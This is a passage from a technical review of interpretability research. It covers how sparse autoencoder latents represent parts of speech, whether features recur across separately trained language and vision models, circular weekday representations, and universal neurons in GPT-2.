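An open class needs about 56 latents on average and a closed class about 15. Earlier work found similar contrasts in individual neurons. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a 2018 analysis of translation models, found information about nouns, verbs and adjectives spread over several dozen neurons, while some closed categories needed fewer than ten. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that closed classes needed fewer neurons in language models too. This is some agreement between different methods, because those neurons, unlike the latents,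 were not trained to be sparse.

However, the contrast may have little to do with grammar. If a class has only a few fixed word forms, a few latents for those forms can cover it, as in the example. Bondielli and colleagues themselves attribute the differences in group size mainly to how much the words vary.

Vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because group sizes change from layer to layer while the words stay the same. Nouns need 12 latents at layer 2, 38 at layer 15 and 34 at layer 30, while adpositions need 71, 35 and 16. Open classes usually need more latents than closed ones, but at layer 2 nouns need fewer than adpositions. The total size of the compact set hardly changes across the three layers, at 530, 501 and 498 latents.

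The compact classifier reached 87% accuracy in cross-validation, which Bondielli and colleagues describe as comparable to using the full dictionary. Accuracy fell to 69% when they replaced half of the selected latents with random ones, and to 24% when they replaced all of them. Because most latents rarely fire, random latents are a weaker control than latents that fire as often as the selected ones.

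### How much the word alone explains

A probe can also succeed by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and retrained the probe. In ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

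Bondielli and colleagues' probe scored 88% on real tags and 54% on random ones. They conclude that the identity of the word plays a minor role. Their comparison with other inputs to the probe makes this doubtful:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Average F1 across tags |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 88% | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Token embeddings | 88% | 0.78 |

Embeddings contain no information about the rest of the sentence, since the model has not yet processed it. A probe that uses only the token's identity therefore does as well as one that uses the SAE's latents. The two probes may make different mistakes, but the SAE probe's score is not evidence that the latents track a word's role in context.

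The random-label control does not settle the matter. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control gives "love" the same label everywhere, though it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Real tags are easier to learn than random ones even without context, because words with the same tag tend to have similar embeddings. That alone could produce much of the gap between 54% and 88%.

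A better test would use only ambiguous words, such as "play", which is a noun or a verb depending on the sentence (Levshina, 2023). A probe on embeddings would give the word the same tag every time, so any advantage for the SAE would have to come from context. Bondielli and colleagues did not run this test, but they found overlap between verbs and nouns in pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink". This suggests that some latents respond to the word whatever its part of speech.

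### Groups that fire on other tags

On held-out sentences, most groups fire on about 95% or more of the tokens with their own tag, but they also fire on many tokens with other tags. A noun activates 2.8 groups on average, including its own, and an interjection activates almost ten.

Some of this overlap follows grammar. Adjectives, which usually modify nouns, often activate the noun group. Some of it follows spelling, because words like "after" and "since" can be prepositions or conjunctions. The interjection tag is a special case because annotators apply it to words such as "like", "well" and "God" when speakers use them as interjections.

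Bondielli and colleagues also built short sentences such as "I see the dog" and treated each group as a detector for its tag. The detectors caught 94% of the tags that were present, but only 19% of their detections were correct. Some of the errors came from latents that respond to the first token of a text. These fired on "I" and looked like pronoun latents, but when the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, they fired on "1" instead.

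### A cluster, a patchwork or a divided direction

If a tag can be recovered from a group of latents but doesn't match any single latent, it might be a property cluster in Boyd's sense. No single latent would be necessary for a word to count as a noun, just as no single property is necessary for an animal to count as a dog.

But the properties in a cluster have to occur together, so that some of them predict the rest. The k* measure requires only one active latent, so a patchwork in which every word has its own latent would pass. Bondielli and colleagues report that at least 1% to 4% of a group's latents usually fire on a token of its tag, or about one of the 34 noun latents. If the others are mostly inactive, the noun group is closer to a patchwork than to a cluster. Measuring how well one latent's activity predicts another's on words the probe has not seen would help decide between the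 two.

The active members of a group can also change without affecting its coverage. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Bondielli and colleagues found that adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" mostly added adjective latents to those already active. Both results can be true, because a noun group still counts as active if one latent in it replaces another.

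The network may instead represent "noun" with one direction that the SAE divides among several latents. Feature absorption could cause this, and k* could then vary even if the network stayed the same. If a noun latent missed 5% of nouns, k* would be 1. If it missed 10%, and each missing word had its own latent and made up 0.5% of all nouns, reaching 95% would take ten more latents, so k* would be 11.

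The results on raw activations are consistent with this possibility. This kind of probe scores each tag along a single direction, and it was more accurate on the activations than on the latents. A tag can therefore match no single latent and still correspond fairly well to one direction. Training SAEs of several sizes on the same layer would help test this possibility, because absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries and should make k* grow with dictionary size.

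A probe could also have built a usable group from latents that have little to do with grammar, such as those for individual words or the first position. The first-token latents show that this happened at least sometimes.

### Whether the model uses the groups

Bondielli and colleagues did not switch any latents off, and they say that a probe's coefficients are not causal evidence. Interventions on narrower grammatical categories have had some success. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), which mainly studied Pythia 70M, found latents that mark plural nouns. Removing them from the subject of a sentence made the model favor singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it favor plural verbs. Latents for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

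More latents marked plural nouns than affected the verb, so a group chosen by a probe probably includes some that the model does not use for agreement. Interventions can mislead too. One latent reliably promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on at the end of phrases like "the dogs that the woman sees". But without intervention, it tracked the number of the noun inside the clause ("woman"), even though the next verb has to agree with "dogs". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also check when a latent is normally active.

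Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues found latents in Llama 3 8B for number, gender and tense that work across many languages, and tested them with interventions (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). Most of these concepts had several widely shared latents, so a grammatical category can be spread over a group of latents even when there is causal evidence for them. Nobody has shown the same for nouns or verbs as a whole.

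### What one SAE per layer leaves open

Bondielli and colleagues checked three layers but used only one SAE for each, all from the same family, so they did not test the effects of dictionary size, sparsity rule or random seed. A new seed could change many of the latents in each group, since Paulo and Belrose found that most latents for another part of the same model did not return with a new seed. The noun group might still need about 34 latents each time, or span much the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents in GPT-2. The SAE's design may also matter. In an artificial language with known parts of speech, Hindupur and colleagues found that SpaDE was better than other SAEs at distinguishing where in a sentence a part of speech occurred.

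An untrained copy of Llama would be a useful control. Random networks preserve word identity, so an SAE trained on one could well have a few latents that cover "and", "or" and "but". It should be much worse at separating "play" the noun from "play" the verb.

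## Whether different models share the same features and categories

Grammatical categories belong to a language, so if Llama contains them, other models of English should too. Interpretability researchers use "universality" for the broader claim that separately trained networks learn the same features.

Bricken and colleagues tested this claim for SAE latents in 2023. They used two one-layer transformers with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds. They could not compare the latents' directions, because each network develops its own axes, and the twelfth number in one network's activation has nothing to do with the twelfth in the other's. Instead, they compared when the latents fire. If aₜ and bₜ are the strengths of two latents on token t of the same text, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the activation correlation is

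r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)²)

Latents in one network had a median correlation of 0.72 with their most correlated latent in the other network, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way.

Two latents that fire together may still affect the output differently. The activations of the two networks' latents for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91, but their direct effects on next-token scores had a correlation of 0.23. Most of the disagreement was over tokens that neither network was likely to predict. When Bricken and colleagues looked only at each latent's effect on the token that actually came next, latents that fired together also tended to help with the same predictions. This check is easier in a one-layer model, where a latent acts almost directly on the output.

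### A different architecture

The two networks differed about as little as separately trained networks can. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made a larger change. They compared Pythia 160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention and instead carries a running state from token to token. They trained an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. Then they searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia latent, using a million tokens of web text. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with itself using newly trained SAEs:

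| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.81 |
| Model seed | 0.76 |
| Architecture | 0.74 |

Each row includes the changes in the rows above it, since a new model also needs new SAEs. The correlation between Pythia and Mamba is 0.26 below 1, but the correlation between two sets of SAEs for the same model is already 0.19 below 1. Changing the architecture adds very little to this gap, though it may add slightly more than the table shows, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidates for each match.

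Matching latents tended to lie at the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba, but the two models' neurons showed almost no similarity.

### Comparing whole feature spaces

Individual latents might differ between two models even if the models arrange their features in similar ways. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this kind of similarity as follows:

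1. Pair each latent in one model with the latent in the other that has the highest activation correlation.
2. Discard pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens have no word in common, and cases where several latents have the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remain.
3. Compare the two sets of decoder directions with measures that do not change when one set is rotated.
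4. Shuffle the pairs at random and repeat the comparison, to see what score chance would give.

One of the two measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distance between every two latents in one model, does the same for their partners in the other, and correlates the lists. For example, "January" being closer to "February" than to "anger" in both models contributes to a high score. The other measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of latents to its main axes and finds linear combinations of those axes that correlate across the pairs. SVCCA is more lenient because it also allows one space to be a stretched version of the other.

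The SVCCA score between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, but still far above chance. The two models' latents therefore span similar spaces, though the distances between latents agree only loosely.

Lan and colleagues also compared latents by subject. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each comparison:

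| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The ranking of subjects by how well they matched differed between the Pythia and Gemma comparisons. Emotions matched best in the Pythia models, while people and roles matched best in the Gemma models. Countries came second in Pythia, but their score in Gemma was not significantly better than chance.

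These groups are also more like lists of words than categories of meaning. GPT-4 supplied keywords for each subject, and a latent counted as part of a group if its top tokens included one of them. In Pythia 70M, four of the 24 "emotion" latents fire on "free", which often has nothing to do with emotion. Lan and colleagues propose a further control, comparing each group with an equal number of well-correlated latents on unrelated subjects. Without it, the scores may reflect how well the latents in a group are paired more than what they have in common.

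### The same space with different axes

Smith's coloured shapes illustrate how two dictionaries can agree about a space and disagree about its latents. Suppose that all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common. One SAE has six latents for colours and shapes, and the other has nine for combinations. The "red" latent fires on 1/3 of inputs and "red triangle" on 1/9, always together with "red". If both fire with strength 1, their correlation is

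r = (1/9 − 1/3 · 1/9) / √(1/3 · 2/3 · 1/9 · 8/9) = (2/27) / (4/27) = 0.5

No latent in either dictionary has a better match than this, although the two dictionaries span the same space.

This helps to reconcile universality with the low overlap between seeds, such as the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama. A partial match of 0.5 raises an average correlation but is left out of a count of matches above a higher threshold. The SAEs also differ, since Wang, Ge and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which several studies found gives more repeatable features than TopK. They also accepted matches from any layer.

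Activation correlation and decoder cosine can also disagree about the same two latents. In Delisle and Tan's example, an SAE splits a dominant direction p between latents along (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Another SAE may replace q with r, a different direction perpendicular to p. Where the activation lies along p, all four latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength, so their activation correlation is 1. But if q and r are perpendicular, the cosine between (p + q)/√2 and (p + r)/√2 is only 0.5, which is below the usual threshold. Conversely, many of Minder and colleagues' decoupled pairs had nearly the same direction in both models but fired in different contexts.

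The measured similarity of two feature spaces also depends heavily on the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs for Pythia 70M that differed only in seed, the SVCCA score for matching layers averaged 0.38. A similar comparison for a one-layer model trained on children's stories gave 0.94. A low score between two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless SAEs trained on the same model agree well with each other.

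### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models at once, as crosscoders do for a base model and its chat version. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three vision models. DINOv2 learns by comparing different views of an image, SigLIP learns to match images with captions, and a ViT learns to classify images. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 latents. At every training step, one model's encoder sets the latents' strengths, and each of the three decoders is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from them.

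A normalised entropy measures how evenly a latent's firing is spread over the three models. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1, meaning they fire about equally often in each model. A second group scored about 0.6. A latent that fired equally often in two models and never in the third would score ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63, so this group is probably mostly latents shared by two models.

A latent can fire equally often in different models but on different parts of an image. On average, only about 27% to 34% of a latent's firings in one model coincided with firings in both of the others. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that latents whose firings coincide more often across models contribute more to the reconstruction, and concluded that the most important concepts are highly universal. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a latent that fires more often has more chances to coincide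 and contributes more on average.

Some of the agreement comes from joint training. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately, only 23% to 38% of its latents had a match, even at a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5. One dictionary can therefore describe all three models, even though separately trained SAEs mostly do not learn the same latents.

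*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agreement the method itself creates. The researchers trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because the models tokenize text differently, the researchers compared activations only at points where all four had processed the same text. Active latents can be selected in two ways. Joint mode combines votes from all four models to select one shared set, which guarantees agreement, while solo mode selects a set for each model separately.

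The choice of mode made a large difference for SPARC, an earlier design. Its correlations between models were higher than SharedSAE's in joint mode but lower in solo mode, where the variance it explained for Gemma fell from 63% to 25%. SharedSAE kept most of its agreement in solo mode. All four models had about 59 of 128 selected latents in common on an average token, and the median correlation was about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. Solo mode doesn't remove the pressure to agree during training, however, so these figures measure how well the models can share a dictionary, not how similar their separate dictionaries would be.

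Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. One was a version of Qwen that uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers. For this model, the frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. The activation strengths of its latents correlated with those of the original models about as well as the original models' correlated with each other.

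*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) finds similar agreement using another method. Adapters translate each model's activations into a common space, where a single TopK SAE with 32 active latents encodes them. Two models share about 24 of the 32 active latents, a Jaccard coefficient of about 0.6. The overlap was no lower for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. But the adapters are designed to make the models' activations interchangeable, so they may account for much of the agreement.

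### Three sources of agreement

Models could agree because of the text, because of the SAEs, or because they arrived separately at the same solution. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Source of agreement | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared text | Untrained networks that read the same text agree about as well as trained ones, and agreement falls when the text changes |
| Shared SAE method | Agreement falls when a method with other assumptions analyses one of the models |
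| Separate arrival at the same solution | Trained models agree better than untrained ones, even with different text and different methods of analysis |

"Shared text" can mean the text used to train the models, to train the SAEs, or to measure correlation. The comparison of Pythia and Mamba varies none of the three, since both models were trained on the same collection and have the same tokenizer. For SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues measured correlation on Wikipedia instead of educational web pages, and agreement barely changed.

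In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five collections of text for each of two text-embedding models. For the same model, SAEs trained on two different collections shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. By comparison, at most 15% of the directions of greatest variance, and usually none, were shared. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. If so, an SAE with too few latents for all of these features learns the ones most common in its training text, and two SAEs share those that are common in both texts. The theory concerns one model at a time, so it does not predict that another model will have the same atomic features.

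As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia 70M with SAEs for a copy whose weights were random except in the embeddings, and found little similarity. This counts against the idea that text alone makes SAEs similar, but only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and these SAEs had trained on much less text than most of the others in the study. A better control would compare two random networks. They would probably agree poorly, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents do not reappear even when researchers train SAEs repeatedly on the same random network, though that result concerns directions rather than activation correlations.

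Less evidence bears on whether the SAE method itself creates some of the agreement between models. Neurons, which don't depend on an SAE, agree much less, both between Bricken and colleagues' transformers and between Pythia and Mamba. SAEs may uncover common structure that neurons obscure, or they may add some of it. The vision models provide a partial answer, because they show that the method does not force every latent to be universal. The same training procedure produced latents for DINOv2 that fire in neither of the other models, including ones for converging lines of perspective and for the top faces of boxes. Such features make sense for a model that learns by comparing views of an image.

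Models trained separately may reach the same solution partly because they share a design. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers must represent certain features as directions because later parts of the network read them with linear maps. They trained a small transformer on modular division, with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as ordinary transformers do in related tasks, and the probe then succeeded too.

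Like a transformer, Mamba adds each layer's output to a running activation through a linear map, so it shares this constraint. The constraint could explain why both models have features that an SAE can find, but not why both have a feature for the same thing.

### Analogous features and inherited ones

Lan and colleagues call matching latents in separately trained models "analogous features", which fits the biological sense of analogy, a similarity that arises without common descent. They claim only a weak form of universality, in which models learn similar relations among features but not identical features. A chat model, however, inherits features from its base model. For Gemma 1 2B and its chat version, about half of the pairs passed the filters, and the SVCCA score was 0.84. Common descent would produce such close agreement, so it is poor evidence that training leads different models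 to the same features.

Wang, Ge and colleagues found a clear analogy between how Pythia-style transformers and Mamba continue a repeated sequence. The two models follow the same algorithm with different components. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, both predict "B". In a transformer, one attention head records at B's position that A came before it, and a second head uses this record when A appears again. To trace the process in Mamba, the researchers replaced the activations along one path at a time with those from an altered text and measured how far the score for "B" fell. The most important path ran through layer 17, where a component that blends neighbouring tokens combines A and B and writes both into the running state one token after B.

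Shared latents can also affect the output of different models differently. Ognev and colleagues took labels that clearly described a latent in one model and applied them to the same latent in the other models. The labels usually still described when the latent fired, although only about 17% of latents had such a label. The clarity of the labels had a correlation of 0.93 between models, but the correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which concerns the latent's effect on the model's output.

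### Comparing categories

Most of this research compares latents or the spaces they span. Wang, Ge and colleagues come closest to comparing categories. They had GPT-4o rate the complexity of Pythia's latents from 1 to 5 and found that simpler latents had better matches in the second Pythia and in Mamba. Latents with correlations close to 1 typically fired on single tokens, such as punctuation marks, digits and word prefixes. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

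A latent's complexity helps predict whether another model has a close match, which is some evidence of projectibility. But activation correlation favours token-level latents. Any two latents that fire only on "span" will correlate almost perfectly, however different the rest of their networks are, while two latents for the same abstract theme may respond most strongly to different examples of it and so score lower.

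The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents for word fragments were the least likely to reappear with a new seed, but both can be true. If two dictionaries both have a latent that fires on "cran", the two latents will fire on the same tokens, even though some dictionaries may not have room for one.

The blind sorting suggested earlier for trained and untrained networks would also work for latents from several models. Researchers could then check whether matched latents fall into the same category more often than chance. The sorting seems feasible. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) had two unrelated language models sort descriptions of latents into concepts, notation, surface forms and generic ones. The two agreed on 92% of the descriptions, compared with about 60% expected by chance. But both judged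 the same descriptions of the same latents, so their agreement reflects the wording of the descriptions and not any similarity between networks.

Ognev and colleagues found that strengthening some of the shared latents moved all four models' text towards the same concept, but strengthening latents that detect particular tokens never did. If the same holds for latents chosen at random, knowing that a latent is token-level would help predict its effect in models from four different developers.

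## Curved feature families and single neurons as alternative units

Almost all of these comparisons between models use SAEs, so the models may look similar partly because researchers divided their activations in the same way. A category that belongs to the network should also appear when researchers divide the activations differently. Researchers can treat a curved family of directions, such as a circle, as a single feature, or study the network's neurons, which exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE.

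### The circle of weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when several dimensions count as one feature. A group of dimensions is reducible, and so doesn't count, if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. Smith's coloured shapes are reducible if colour and shape occur independently, so the definition then favours the dictionary with six latents over the one with nine. If most triangles were red, colour and shape would not be independent, and the definition might not favour the six-latent dictionary.

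A circle is irreducible because, however we rotate the axes, a point's position along one axis limits its position along the other to two values, both usually nonzero.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues started from SAE latents:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions are similar.
2. Rebuild each activation from the latents of one group only.
3. Plot the results along their main axes and look at the shape.

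Engels and colleagues found a group of features in GPT-2 in which the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. Two other groups had similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. When the researchers ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by irreducibility, the group for days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. They do not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

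Two latents are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would be active on almost every weekday. The sparsity rule therefore favours using many latents, each pointing straight at one day. Circular features are compatible with superposition. A 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that features can have several dimensions as long as they still combine linearly.

The circle also appears without an SAE. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the raw activations for each weekday over many short sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The shortest closed route through the seven averages always followed calendar order, which is unlikely to be luck because there are 360 possible routes.

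### What models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The plane from the SAE groups worked nearly as well at layer 8 as one fitted to these prompts, and it carried over much better to layer 6. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so the circle alone doesn't show that a model can do this task.

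*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the month question's sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers such as 114 as matches for 14), and never a month. The answer starts to emerge at layer 18, but a circle for it becomes detectable only at layers 22 to 25.

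The two results are compatible. The experiments by Engels and colleagues show that later layers use the circle to identify the starting day, but they do not show how those layers do the addition. The addition also uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years.

Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday on the circle of weekdays, which suggested that points between days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this. In Llama, clock times moved an activation by at most about 6 degrees, roughly as far as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute, while an equally strong push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one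 to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. Activations moved from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, not around it. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They describe the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the seven weekday words in the model's vocabulary. Weekdays are also discrete, so a concept like colour may behave differently.

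### Seven latents or twenty

The circle illustrates why a count of latents can mislead. Consider a feature that can take any position on a circle of radius 1, as hue might. One dictionary covers it with 7 evenly spaced latents and another with 20. If only the nearest latent is active, at its best strength, the results are:

| Latents | Farthest a point can be from a latent | Average squared error |
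|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.7° | 6.4% |
| 20 | 9° | 0.8% |

If two neighbouring latents can be active at once, both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly. The dictionary an SAE learns therefore depends on how many spare latents it has and how many can be active at once.

Two ways of matching the dictionaries give contradictory answers. Each of the 20 latents lies within 25.7 degrees of one of the 7, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so nearest-neighbour matching counts all 20 as shared. One-to-one matching leaves 13 of the 20 without a partner. Both dictionaries contain the circle, which is a fact about the network, but the number of latents each dictionary uses to represent it is not.

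A dictionary can also use a few latents as shared coordinates, like the horizontal and vertical axes of a graph. Two would be enough if activation strengths could be negative, but an ordinary SAE, where they can't be, would generally need three or four. Each would be active over a large part of the circle. Using coordinates changes how the latents are categorized as well as how many there are. A latent that covers one narrow stretch gets a precise label, such as "shades of red", while a coordinate that is active from yellow through green to blue gets a vague one, and a judge might call it abstract or fail to label it.

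Weekdays are a special case. If the network has seven weekday states, a dictionary with seven weekday latents would have the right number. But a dictionary with twenty could rebuild the same seven points, perhaps by dividing Mondays according to context, so the evidence for seven states has to come from something other than the number of latents. Gupta and colleagues drew on their steering experiments and on web text, where the raw activations formed seven clusters once they subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause in all seven days alike.

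### How SAEs divide curved families in practice

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold, which here means a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for a concept lie. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the shape and is active at every point of it. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and few patches overlap. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping patches, with several active at each point. Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, gives temperature as an example in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its account for general readers. A latent for cold weather fires at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat fires at the other, but neither latent indicates that there is a scale between them.

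The researchers first tested synthetic data, in which every example was the sum of four shapes drawn from a set of 48, including circles, spheres and spirals. They trained TopK SAEs with K between 3 and 25. As K rose, the shapes went from shattered to captured to diluted, so the outcome depends on the sparsity rule even when the shapes stay fixed. The best value of K is less clear, since it is near 4 by one of the paper's measures and between about 8 and 16 by another. The second range is easier to explain, because the shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once would take about ten active latents.

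They then studied nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including colours, ages, years and weekdays, with SAEs of five designs. If an SAE captured a shape, a few latents would reconstruct it as well as the whole dictionary does, but the reconstruction kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions the shape spans. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. However, they report an average over concepts and designs, not how many concepts each SAE captured, shattered or diluted, and the individual plots vary. On the weekday circle, latents tend to specialise in single days, which looks closer to shattering. For years, most SAEs have some latents for the final digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

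The boundary between the regimes is also partly a convention. Bhalla and colleagues estimate a coupling for each pair of latents, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the rest of the dictionary. They then average the signs:

ρ = (positive pairs − negative pairs) / all pairs

A small group with ρ near 1 has captured the shape, a large group with ρ near −1 has shattered it, and a large group with ρ in between has diluted it. Suppose two neighbouring latents are active at each point of a circle, and only neighbours have positive couplings. With 7 latents, 7 pairs are positive and 14 are negative, so ρ is −0.33. With 20 latents, 20 pairs are positive and 170 are negative, so ρ is −0.79. If the cut-off is 0.5, the smaller group counts as diluted and the larger one as shattered, although both cover the circle in the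 same way.

Couplings are more useful for finding the groups. In a test on three known shapes, couplings separated the latents of one shape from those of another, but the measure Engels and colleagues had used, similarity between decoder directions, did not. The method also found a family that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different designs. Individual latents matched poorly across SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely on the positions of points along a given curve. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents may be another example, since their subspace recurred but its axes did not. Some of this agreement is automatic, because any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve the shape they form. The agreement is good evidence that different SAEs contain the same curve,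 but much weaker evidence that the network uses it.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

The neurons in this research are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. If neuron j has strength aⱼ on a token, the layer changes the activation x to

x + Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is a vector that stays the same whatever the text. A neuron thus resembles a latent, with one direction that it detects and another that it contributes. But a researcher doesn't choose how many neurons there are when analysing the network.

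In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Over 100 million tokens, they measured how strongly each neuron in one model correlated with its best match in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, to test whether individual neurons matched better than arbitrary directions. By their criterion, 1,253 of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons were universal, compared with about 4% of neurons in GPT-2 Small and 1% in Pythia 160M.

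They sorted many of the universal neurons into families, most of which have a rough equivalent among SAE latents:

| Neuron family | What its members respond to or do | Closest latents |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word | Token-level |
| Alphabet | Respond to a letter, and more weakly to tokens that begin with it | "Starts with S" and similar |
| Previous-token | Respond to the token before, such as one with a comma | Contextual |
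| Position | Respond to how far into the text a token is | Dense position latents |
| Syntax | Respond to negation, plurals or verb forms | Latents for grammatical categories |
| Semantic | Respond to topics, regions or languages | Contextual or abstract |
| Entropy | Make the next prediction more or less certain | Nullspace |

The families have some projectibility. For example, unigram neurons are mostly in the first two layers and previous-token neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6, even though Gurnee and colleagues did not sort the neurons by layer. The families also recur across seeds, but this is not a separate finding, because the researchers sorted only neurons that had already recurred.

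A different result avoids this problem. Some neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, and others lower them. When Gurnee and colleagues examined all the neurons in each model, they found that neurons that raise scores became common from about halfway through the network, then gave way to neurons that lower them in the last layers. All five GPT-2 Medium models had this pattern, and five Pythia models of different sizes had much the same one. So a category of neuron can recur across models, at similar depths, even when few of the individual neurons in it do.

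A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons emerge early in training and that removing them makes predictions clearly worse. But Gurnee and colleagues took the low overall share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes.

### The return to neurons in 2026

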